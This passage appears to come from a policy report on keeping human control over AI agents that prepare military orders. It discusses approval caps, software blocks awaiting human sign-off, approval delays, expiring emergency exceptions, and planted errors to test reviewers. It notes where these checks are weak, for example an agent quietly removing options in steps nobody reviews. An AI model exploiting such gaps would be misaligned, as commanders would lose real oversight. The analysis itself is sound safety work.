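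Capping nominations at, say, 20 an hour for each officer reduces the load, but the surplus waits or never reaches anyone. The cap also gives the agent's ranking more weight, because an agent with 60 candidates for one officer would hold back 40. A commander could recover some control by setting the ranking criteria and having someone check a sample of the 40. The headquarters would also have to limit how many nominations an officer can approve at once, or the officer could approve all 20 with one click.

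Software can also block an action, such as sending a message to a firing unit, until a person approves it. In some designs that Richard and colleagues describe, engineers verify the rules before the agent goes into use, so each check is only a quick comparison. Checks that rely on another AI model are slower, and designers must trade speed against accuracy and cost.

Human approval will usually cause most of the delay. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to prepare an order, and three of them change another system. Approving every step at 30 seconds each would add 20 minutes, while approving only the three changes would add 90 seconds. Approving only the changes is better for most staff work, provided that a search or calculation in the other 37 steps doesn't remove an option without the reviewer noticing.

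This kind of block is the strongest protection against formal delegation, because somebody would have to change the rule, which would leave a record. It does little about nominal approval, because it can't make the officer read the proposal. It also can't stop an agent from misunderstanding the commander's intent, because nobody knows how to write a precise rule against that.

Any exception to these measures for an attack on the force itself should expire after perhaps an hour unless the commander renews it, because Patriot crews kept using the automatic mode long after the emergency that justified it had ended. The number of hours a headquarters spends under the exception each month would be another useful sign that review is giving way.

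Planting errors among the proposals would slow review the least. Adding 20 to every 1,000 proposals would increase the workload by about 2%, and the results would help a commander decide whether the slower measures are worthwhile. A cell that catches 18 of the 20 while spending 30 seconds on each proposal probably doesn't need a three-minute minimum. If it catches only four, the commander can weigh the 16 missed errors against the time saved.
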